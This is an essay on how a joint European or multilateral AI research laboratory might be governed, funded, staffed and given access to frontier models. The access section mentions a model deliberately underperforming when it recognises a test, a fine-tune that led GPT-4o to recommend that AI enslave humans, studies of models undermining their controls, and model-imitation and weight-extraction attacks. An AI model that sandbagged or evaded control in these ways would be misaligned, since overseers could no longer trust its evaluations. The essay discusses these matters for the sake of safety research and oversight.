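| What a decision needs | Can A block it alone at first? | Can A block it alone after paying more? | Can C, D and E outvote A and B? | Can A and B decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five states | No | No | Yes | No |
| All five states | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| States paying more than half | No | No | No | Yes |
| States paying at least two-thirds | No | Yes | No | No |
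| Three states that together pay at least 55% | No | No | No | No |

The last rule is a double majority, which protects both the small members and those that pay most. EU governments use a similar rule for many laws. A law needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, and blocking it takes at least four states. Under a double majority, A can still gain some influence by paying more. At first, it needs B or C as an ally to block a decision, but after it has paid more, it can do so with any other member.

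Founders could also fix the votes when they sign the agreement and treat later payments as gifts or loans. Large payers may then refuse to help in a crisis, so the members should decide in advance how to share a cost overrun. For instance, all members could cover the first 10% in proportion to their normal payments, and anything more would require a new agreement.

Voting rules can't stop A from leaving and taking 42% of the budget with it. ITER's members guarded against this by forbidding anyone to withdraw for the first ten years. A member that leaves later still has to pay its share of the construction costs, and the European Union, as host, can't withdraw at all. Without such strict terms, the largest payer could threaten to leave in order to get what the voting rules were meant to deny it.

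### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). They want to pool public computing power and private investment to create a laboratory.

According to the news site Libnanews, the states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, to combine their computing capacity with capacity available at European level. Under the plan, the consortium will be a shareholder in the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

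An EDIC is a legal form that the EU created in 2022 so that member states could run digital projects together without a new treaty. At least three member states must apply, and the Commission then sets up the consortium by a formal decision. Other states can join EFAI's consortium later. Using this existing form should save the founders years, though each state must still follow its own procedures before it takes part.

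Separating the consortium from the laboratory is sensible. Ministers can argue about whose supercomputer to use without deciding which research team deserves computing time. The states also keep their machines if the laboratory fails. The consortium will still have considerable influence as a shareholder, and the laboratory's independence will depend on rules that aren't public yet.

The founders expect the first phase to mobilise more than €1 billion, though not all of it in cash. Libnanews reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and help from engineers. The states are also studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, and whether it would be enough depends partly on how many of them can work together.

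Accounts differ on who promised the €800 million. Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium* attributes the whole sum, and a little more, to AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Libnanews describes them as two of several founding partners and notes that the launch statement doesn't specify how much each will give, or how much will be cash. The split matters because, even without a vote, companies that supply most of the resources will have influence, as Germany and Britain did at CERN in 1994.

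### What EFAI's founders have not decided

The laboratory has no director yet, and the states still have to create both legal bodies and reserve the computing time. They haven't said how many hours each state will provide or at which sites. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* also gives the second quarter of 2027 as the planned start, which leaves little time.

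An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help choose the director, the first research topics and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members serve as individuals and don't represent their countries. They include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, although Switzerland isn't one of the seven founders, and Piotr Sankowski, who directs a Polish AI research institute.

Accounts differ even on the purpose. Telecompaper describes a laboratory for frontier AI models that would make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. Hürriyet Daily News describes the seven states' public-private collaboration as a way to foster new start-ups. Libnanews describes research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors, such as models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action. A laboratory could do some of each,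 but a director with limited computing time would have to choose between them.

The founders say they want open science and also expect some results to lead to new companies. They haven't chosen the licences for results, models or model weights. They should choose them before the first valuable discovery, because afterwards every member will know which rule would benefit it most.

Neither Libnanews nor Super Express reports how the consortium's members will divide their votes. If votes were proportional to the computing time each state supplied, and important decisions needed a two-thirds majority, a state that supplied 40 million of the 100 million hours would have a veto. The founders would also need an exchange rate between old and new chips, because an hour on a 2027 chip will be worth much less in 2031. Without one, a state could keep claiming the same number of hours and votes as its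 chips aged.

### A European blueprint with powerful programme directors

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the €30–35 billion plan for a European "CERN for AI", has also proposed how the institution's members might govern it. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) borrows much of the design from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA.

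At most public research funders, scientists apply for money and a committee ranks their proposals. DARPA instead hires a programme manager for a few years, sets them a difficult goal, and gives them a budget and the freedom to choose the teams. The manager can support an idea that most experts dislike and stop a project that isn't working. This suits AI because a research problem may be out of date by the time a committee has taken a year to award a grant.

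The European institution would have two tracks. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund work at universities and companies, and in-house teams would do research that needs tight security or close daily contact. A board of representatives from the member countries would sit above both tracks and guard the institution's mission, and the member countries would keep ultimate control. Two independent expert boards, one for the mission and one for scaling and deployment, would check the work and publish their feedback.

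Strong oversight restricts directors' freedom, but a programme director who trains a dangerous model could do far more damage than one who wastes money on a bad theory. The members could let directors choose their research topics and teams freely but require the scaling board's approval before any training run above a certain size. They should also set a deadline for the board's answer, because a six-month wait would cancel out the speed that justified this institutional model.

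Petropoulos and colleagues would start with countries from the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Further members could join in lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology. These countries will accept limited access more easily if they also pay less.

For the legal form, they recommend a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They based this on a comparison of legal options that they commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit. They argue that the form is accountable and would still let the institution act like a start-up, though the second claim is optimistic for a body under EU rules. The EU already uses a Joint Undertaking to buy supercomputers with its member states, so officials know how the form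 works.

EU governments would also adopt the regulation that creates the Joint Undertaking, so the non-EU founders (Britain, Switzerland and Canada) would join under a law they had no vote on. A separate agreement could guarantee their rights, but negotiating it would take up some of the time saved by using an existing legal form.

Most of the money would come from the EU, the member countries and strategic private partners. The institution could add to it by licensing technology, renting out spare computing capacity and taking industry money for particular programmes. Renting out capacity gives managers a reason to keep paying customers on the machines even when the institution's own researchers need them, so the members should limit it from the beginning.

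### Stanford's Multilateral AI Research Institute

A design from Stanford University would start with a much simpler structure. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) in March 2021. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, developed the recommendation into this design in 2022.

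MAIRI would have its own laboratory at an established American academic institution, perhaps with satellite centres elsewhere. It would do basic and applied research, study how to govern AI, and run fellowships and conferences. The host would provide administration and academic independence from the first day. Most of the people who proposed MAIRI work at Stanford, an obvious candidate to host it, but their argument that an existing host would save time is still a good one.

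The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, would anchor MAIRI through a cooperative agreement. This is like a grant, except that the agency stays closely involved in the work. The United States and like-minded countries would jointly govern and fund the institute. Their founding agreement would cover its values, research agenda and protection against the theft or misuse of research.

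The case for MAIRI rests partly on evidence that international teams do influential work. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of ten countries' publications from 2010 to 2019, in which papers with authors from several countries were more often among the most cited in their field, and papers with authors from four or more countries most often of all. This is encouraging but doesn't show that a joint institute would improve research, because excellent scientists find it easier to attract foreign partners.

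MAIRI could probably open years before an institution like the European one, and it would cost its members much less to try. But it would depend heavily on one government. In 2025, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. The same year, the administration tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, but a court blocked the move. A foreign government that had paid for places at an American university would have had little control over either decision.

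Zhang and colleagues suggest that, once MAIRI has matured, the US government could turn it into a federally funded research and development centre, a type of long-term public laboratory such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. This might give MAIRI steadier funding, but it would tie the institute even more closely to the United States. It would make more sense for the other members to gain control as the institute grows.

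The members could start with a temporary arrangement, an idea borrowed from CERN's temporary council. The first agreement would let a university host the institute for five years while the members negotiated a permanent body that they owned together. It would also say who gets the equipment, the data and the staff contracts if the negotiations fail, which would give members some protection against a host reluctant to end the temporary arrangement.

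## Obtaining enough computing power, money and researchers

An institution's budget depends mostly on its aim. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute of about 14 scholars who would work out basic concepts for governing AI, much as researchers at the RAND Corporation once did for nuclear deterrence. It would cost about $12 million a year. The European frontier developer that Juijn and colleagues want would spend more than 700 times as much each year.

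### The bill for a frontier developer

In 2024, Juijn and colleagues proposed a laboratory that could compete with the leading companies by 2026. They estimated that it would cost €31.5 billion over three years and asked for €30–35 billion.

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
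| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A percentage of the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other running costs | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

More than three-quarters of the money goes to equipment and buildings. The electricity figure looks too high, since the estimate's own assumptions give about €0.9 billion, but correcting it barely changes the total.

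Each superchip contains two AI chips. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, based on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, so the whole order would equal about a million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The European laboratory would therefore have had about as much computing power as Meta's, though these estimates are rough (the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million).

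The comparison is more favourable to Europe than it looks, because OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training. It used the rest to answer questions from around a billion users. A joint institution with no customers could use all its computing power for research, and a million H100-equivalents would have been slightly more than OpenAI used for research and training.

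But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadruples twice more and the share used for research stays the same, a European cluster that opens at the end of 2027 will have about 7% of OpenAI's research capacity. OpenAI also expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the European plan would spend on everything in three years. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026).

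### The price of staying at the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the largest single training run and the largest single computing cluster for each year to 2028.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

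The estimates start from the $480 million it cost to train Grok 4 and the $3 billion of hardware used for Grok 3, both models by xAI (now SpaceXAI). They extend past trends by multiplying the cost of a training run by 2.4 each year and the cost of a cluster by 1.9. The cost of a run includes its share of the hardware, so adding the two rows would count some chips twice. Neither row includes researchers' pay.

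These projections could easily be too low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast clusters worth hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. Abecassis and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's warning that the method behind such figures is unreliable.

Even on the lower projections, a single large payment won't keep an institution at the frontier. If its members bought the leading cluster of 2026 and kept it until 2028, it would have cost 28% as much as the leading cluster of 2028. Buying the leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2028 would cost about $37 billion in total. Founders who want a frontier developer should therefore agree on a series of purchases in advance, or accept that they are paying for one attempt.

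Abecassis and colleagues reply that the members don't need to match American spending. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral built models somewhat behind the frontier for much less money, and a partnership could look for better methods instead of buying more chips. Similarly, Juijn and colleagues would divide the laboratory's work into three to ten programmes, each trying an approach that the big companies have neglected.

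This is a reasonable way to look for a breakthrough, but it spreads the chips thinly. With ten equal programmes, each would get about 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, a single data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, already had that many in September 2024, and the largest site's total has doubled about every seven months since. The director would need the authority to take chips from the other nine programmes when one starts to succeed, but probably won't get it if every member country has a favourite programme.

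### What 100 million GPU-hours could do

The founders of the European Future AI Initiative are considering a much smaller commitment of 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If repairs and gaps between jobs left them idle a fifth of the time, the states would need about 14,300 chips.

Abecassis and colleagues put American computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s. If the European chips were as powerful as H100s, 11,400 of them would be about 1% of that. But the American figure must be far too low, since OpenAI alone was using more than that two months later. The figure comes from a list of known clusters that leaves out many others.

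Newer estimates put the European share much lower. Companies worldwide had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States therefore has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, so 11,400 chips are less than 0.1% of the US total.

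With even a small share, the laboratory could train a good model of its own and still have computing time for experiments, though it couldn't build a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough to train between three and four models like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Juijn and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations, which the same chips could perform in about four weeks. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a year's supply would be worth $250 million, about half the cost of the leading training run of 2025 and 4% of the projected cost of the leading run of 2028.

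Testing uses much less computing power. In the joint cybersecurity exercise of 2025, each open model made ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. If each attempt occupied an eight-chip server for an hour, testing one model would take 9,520 GPU-hours, and the laboratory could repeat the exercise about 10,000 times a year.

The founders should also write a rule for increasing the institution's supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total grew as fast, a fixed number of computing hours would fall to about a fortieth of its original share of that total by the fifth year.

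### Which safety research needs the largest machines

Safety research ranges from writing procedures to training a new kind of model, so its costs vary widely. The entries in this table are judgements.

| Research | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Procedures for reporting accidents or checking an agreement | Almost none |
| Designing tests and improving automatic judges | A few servers |
| Testing a finished frontier model | Modest, if the developer gives access |
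| Studying what happens inside a model | A few chips for a small model, thousands for a frontier one |
| Checking whether a safety method still works as models grow | Repeated training runs of increasing size |
| Building a frontier model with a safer design | As much as any frontier developer |

Juijn and colleagues think further progress in interpretability will take large amounts of compute. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for finding recognisable concepts inside its small Gemma 2 models. Making the tools took about 15% as much compute as training the version with 9 billion weights. If the same percentage applied to Llama 3.1 405B, similar tools would use 4% of the 100 million GPU-hours. For a model that took ten times as much compute to train, they would use 40%. Researchers may find methods that need less compute, but a laboratory that wants to look inside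 the newest models shouldn't assume university equipment will be enough.

Researchers can often find out whether a safety method works on large models without training the largest one. They try the method on a series of models, each ten times as expensive as the one before, and see whether the results get better or worse. If the biggest costs a tenth as much as a frontier training run, the whole series costs about 11% as much as that run. At the prices Abecassis and colleagues project, the series would cost about $130 million in 2026 and $730 million in 2028. However, a trend can change just beyond the largest model tested, and some dangerous abilities may appear only at the frontier.

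A safety laboratory could keep a modest cluster of its own for everyday work and reserve a much larger one for a few weeks a year. It would then pay for frontier-scale compute only when an experiment needed it.

### Finding the money and the chips

Governments would struggle to find the €10.5 billion a year that the plan by Juijn and colleagues requires. The EU's entire research programme, Horizon Europe, has a little over €95 billion for seven years, so the plan would take more than three-quarters of its average annual budget. Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simply move that much within the EU budget.

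Juijn and colleagues suggest that EU countries borrow together, as they did when they raised more than €700 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic. The laboratory would then need a plan to repay the debt, which would push it towards developing products that sell. Alternatively, the European Commission, member states and companies could each pay part of the cost. Juijn and colleagues warn that some companies might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, so the contract should prevent investors from deciding when a model is released.

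Before promising public money, a government should ask whether private investors would pay for the same work anyway. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) offers a framework for considering when public or private funding is appropriate. Private money is plainly available for another general-purpose chatbot, but it may not be for a long study of a neglected safety method.

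Even a rich institution can have trouble buying chips. CNAS reports that chip factories' capacity is becoming a firm limit on how fast companies can expand. Renting is quicker, but the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so an institution that wants to be independent of them has few suppliers to rent from.

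Existing plans could provide some of the computing power. Abecassis and colleagues expect five European gigafactories to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, these would exceed the 400,000 chips in the plan by Juijn and colleagues. But European companies also want to use the gigafactories, and the operators need paying customers. A promise of access is therefore of little use to a laboratory unless it specifies how many hours of computing time the laboratory will get and what priority its jobs will have.

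Juijn and colleagues point out that, if the project fails, its owners can rent out the machines. This would recover some of the money, but they would soon be unable to recover most of it, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. After three years, the same money buys more than twice as much computing power. The members should therefore buy the chips in several batches, so that each delay costs them less. Buyers of AI chips know the price, unlike ITER's members, who had to pay more when engineers changed unfinished designs. Their risk is that the chips will be old before the building is ready.

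### What a business test can show

RAND's 2025 assessment of the five concepts of a CERN for AI starts with CERN's history. It then proposes using the "five forces", a business strategy framework, to estimate which concept might deliver the most value and what would make each one hard to carry out. The business scholar Michael Porter devised the framework in 1979 to explain why some industries are more profitable than others.

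The next table illustrates the method by applying the five forces to a frontier developer and a safety laboratory. The scoring is not RAND's own.

| Force | Joint frontier developer | Joint safety laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rivals | Companies with far more money and experience | Few, since much of the work can't be sold |
| New competitors | Another country or company may find a cheaper method | Another laboratory would mostly help |
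| Suppliers | Chip makers and top researchers can demand a lot | Developers can refuse access to their models |
| Customers | Members' own companies may prefer a better foreign model | Developers may ignore the findings |
| Substitutes | Open models are cheap and often good enough | Companies' safety teams and government institutes do some of the same work |

A frontier developer faces strong pressure from every side. A safety laboratory has fewer competitors, but its most important suppliers are also the companies it may criticise. Its founders should therefore use their bargaining power to secure access to models rather than a slightly cheaper data centre.

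Porter's forces measure how easily an organisation can earn a profit, and a good safety laboratory might never earn one. If it published a method that made every company's models safer, it would have done what its members paid for, even though it had given away its only product. Porter's forces are therefore more useful for finding the obstacles to a project than for deciding whether the public needs it.

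### Paying researchers, or giving them chips

An average of €500,000 a year is very high for public science. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. But leading companies can pay much more. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. One year of that would pay more than 100 people at the €500,000 average. Such offers are rare, and the typical gap is much smaller, but they go to the researchers a new laboratory would most like to hire.

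A few highly paid employees can take up much of the payroll. If 100 of the 3,000 employees earned €5 million each, the budget would leave an average of about €345,000 for each of the other 2,900. Governments would also have to defend the high salaries to voters, and other employees might resent them. At JET, unequal pay for similar work led to litigation.

Access to chips can make up for some of the difference. According to Juijn and colleagues, many academics left for companies because universities couldn't let them test their ideas on a large scale. Their plan provides about 333 H100-equivalents per employee. A director with the European initiative's 11,400 chips could hire only 34 people at that ratio. But a small laboratory where everyone can run serious experiments may attract better researchers than a large one where they wait months to use the chips.

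Juijn and colleagues also credit the appointment of well-known leaders with attracting other technical staff. Britain's institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its American counterpart recruited Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. Juijn and colleagues want most researchers to work in one lively, well-connected city, but would put the chips wherever there is enough land and electricity.

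Europe has enough AI students. It produces 12% of top-tier AI undergraduates, compared with 18% for the United States, but only 71% of the AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe stay to work there, and more than 13% leave for the United States. A joint laboratory might persuade some of them to stay, which is usually easier than persuading researchers who have settled in the United States to return.

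### The 87 researchers who might come home

Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about bringing people back. They write that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. A partnership of middle powers could therefore "call home" many of them with good pay, enough compute and a responsible mission.

To count these researchers, they took the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on their Google Scholar profiles in October 2025 and looked up where each came from and where each worked. This is a quick and sensible way to get a list, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

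The 87 include anyone born outside the United States and China, even people who have worked in California for 30 years or who come from countries that might never join the partnership. Abecassis and colleagues don't say how many already work outside those two countries, although those people would be the easiest to recruit. Someone's country of birth is also weak evidence of whether they want to move back there.

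Citations also build up over decades, so the list favours famous senior scientists. Many of the engineers who know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together publish little, because their employers treat the methods as trade secrets. Researchers who have no profile or chose a different label don't appear.

The claim does show that the talent didn't all originate in two countries. Before relying on it, a founder should ask 50 of the people the project needs whether they would come, on what salary and for how long. Abecassis and colleagues themselves think that Meta, despite having plenty of chips and data, struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers.

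### How the Human Brain Project lost its scientists

Stix (2021) names the Human Brain Project, alongside CERN, as a possible model for European work on AI. The Human Brain Project is also a good example of how a large programme can lose the support of the people it depends on.

The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as a "flagship" in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had promised to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. Many of his colleagues thought nobody knew enough about the brain to do this. They feared that one man's theory would take money and attention from the rest of the field.

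In 2014, the project's leaders removed much of the research on thinking and behaviour from its core plan. More than 150 scientists soon threatened to boycott the project in an open letter that criticised its narrow goals and secretive management. About 800 people eventually signed. An independent committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015, and a larger board replaced the small executive group that Markram had helped lead.

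The project then concentrated on databases, brain atlases and computing tools. When it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced useful research, but had not simulated a whole human brain.

An AI institution could make the same mistake if politicians choose a famous scientist with one exciting theory and ask everyone else to help prove it. The programmes that Juijn and colleagues propose would reduce this danger, provided their directors disagree with one another. The founders should also let outside researchers comment on the plan before they settle the budget, and publish the reasons whenever they close a programme. If respected scientists stop applying for jobs or grants, the members should find out why before they approve the next budget.

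### Taking safety experts from the companies that need them

Few people know how to make a frontier model safer, and many of them work for the companies that build such models. Ho and colleagues worry that their proposed AI Safety Project might draw these experts away. A company could then release its next model on schedule with fewer people to find its faults.

The effect of hiring researchers away from AI companies depends on what they were doing and who replaces them. The public probably gains if someone moves from making a chatbot more polite to customers to studying deception, but probably loses if the only person who understands a model's dangerous abilities leaves a month before its release. The company may also fill the job by hiring from a university, which passes the shortage on to the university.

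Dual appointments, in which researchers split their week between a company and the joint laboratory, could reduce the damage. Geoffrey Hinton had a similar arrangement, dividing his time between Google and the University of Toronto for about ten years. Researchers would stay familiar with the newest models, and the laboratory would learn which problems developers have.

If the laboratory hires ten of a company's 40 safety researchers, the company loses a quarter of its safety staff. If the ten instead split their time equally between the two, the company loses only an eighth, but the laboratory gets only half as much work. Dual appointments therefore don't increase the number of experts. To do that, each of the ten could spend some of their laboratory time training two newcomers, who would make up for the lost hours within a year or two.

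Dual appointments also divide people's loyalty. A researcher who owns shares in a company shouldn't help judge whether its model is safe, or examine a competitor's secrets. The laboratory should have such people work on general methods and let full-time staff test particular models. It should also pay for its share of their time, because a researcher whose whole salary comes from the company may hesitate to publish something the company dislikes.

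## Giving researchers access to models and deciding what to publish

Companies that own frontier models have strong reasons to deny a safety laboratory's researchers access to those models. The laboratory must also decide which of its results to publish, because publishing helps careful developers everywhere but also lets careless developers and criminals read the results.

### Five levels of access

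Most people only send a model questions and read its answers, but a researcher may need to see much more.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the researchers can only send queries, they might find that it answers 20% of their test questions correctly and refuses most of the others. They can't tell how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. The developer then removes the safeguards (the training that makes the model refuse and the filters that block dangerous answers), and the score rises to 50%.

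The model might still be answering badly on purpose because it recognises a test. To check, the researchers could fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. If training on 50 correct answers raises its score on new questions to 80%, it probably already had more knowledge than its earlier answers showed, since 50 examples can't teach much biology. They could also search its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for a pattern that appears when it recognises a test. With a copy of the weights, they could do all of this on their own machines without the developer knowing what they were looking for.

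| Access | Research it permits | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Comparing models, testing languages, looking for jailbreaks | Competitors imitate the model from its answers |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Measuring the most harm the model could do | Someone misuses the unprotected model |
| Fine-tuning | Finding hidden abilities, studying the effects of bad training data | Users train the safeguards away |
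| Internal activations | Interpretability, including signs of deception | Researchers learn how the model works |
| Full weights | Almost any experiment, without the developer watching | The developer loses control of the model |

Researchers can do a lot of research on a model without having its weights. In 2025, a group used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't give users the weights, to train GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as recommending that AI enslave humans.

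Ho and colleagues think researchers can design tests and practise attacks on a model using only queries. Interpretability research needs the weights and the architecture (the model's design), but it may not need the newest model. A founder should therefore negotiate access project by project instead of always asking for the deepest access.

### Why companies refuse the deeper levels

Theft is the simplest reason. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so someone could carry a secret model of the same size out of a building on a portable drive.

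A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing it. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, then less than $100 training a small open model, Alpaca, on them. Alpaca behaved much like the original in short conversations, though later research found that imitations copy a model's style more easily than its abilities. Queries can also reveal parts of a model's design. In 2024, researchers used them to extract a complete layer of weights from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20.

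Companies' trade secrets cause the hardest arguments, because an evaluator may need them to judge the risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Companies have an additional reason to refuse a joint laboratory access to their models. If the laboratory is a treaty organisation, its protection from lawsuits might leave a company with nobody to sue if its secrets leaked. The founding agreement should waive that protection for claims over stolen secrets, or let an arbitrator award compensation.

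### Four remedies and their costs

Ho and colleagues suggest that a safety laboratory could separate information, control access to models, review work internally and restrict its membership. They hope this can reduce the risk of leaks while leaving the research open to proper scientific scrutiny. But each measure makes that scrutiny harder.

**Separated information** means that each team sees only what it needs. One team might read an agent's conversations while another examines its training data, so neither could reconstruct the model. But perhaps nobody would notice that a strange document in the training data explains a strange conversation, so a few trusted people would need to see both.

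**Staged access** lets researchers start with an older model or a few kinds of query and get deeper access as they prove reliable. This takes time. If each of three stages takes four months, researchers wait a year for a model that was the newest when they started but no longer is.

**Internal review** means someone checks each result before it leaves the laboratory. Reviewers can catch a dangerous detail, but they can also delay embarrassing findings or call them trade secrets. Companies should be able to object to a particular sentence, but they shouldn't make the final decision.

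**Restricted membership** reduces both the number of people who could steal something and the number who can check the work. Chinese developers would have little reason to trust a finding from a laboratory that won't show Chinese scientists the evidence.

Technical limits can replace some of these restrictions. If the connection out of the laboratory's secure cluster carried only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than two years to copy an 810-gigabyte model through it. Researchers could still send out more text each day than they could read. But the main activations of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 4 megabytes for each token (a word or part of a word), so the activations for a single paragraph would use up the day's limit. Interpretability researchers would have to do their analysis inside the cluster and send out only the conclusions.

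### What governments and non-profits can see

In August 2024, the American AI safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the British institute tested new models from both companies before release. In 2025, Anthropic let the two institutes test a model without safeguards and compare it with protected versions.

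These agreements are voluntary, and each covers one institute and one company. Even if the American and British governments joined a joint laboratory, it would need its own agreements, or permission for the institutes to share what they learn.

Non-profit evaluators have also had some private access. METR, which tests frontier models and takes no payment from AI companies for this work, used unpublished material to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the evidence in the report itself inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

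### The September 2026 commitments

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. These outside experts would work inside the company with ongoing, "employee-like" access, check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has done much of this. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit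 that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

A separate METR investigation, which began before the September commitment, shows what deep access can achieve. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

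Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drove the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. The danger is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR did at least publish a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and a joint laboratory should do the same.

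In November, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, with narrower access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Goodfire's work comes closest to interpretability research on a frontier model, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

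Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which its staff can read models' raw reasoning and see unpublished tests. Transluce doesn't consider this comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not its test results for at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

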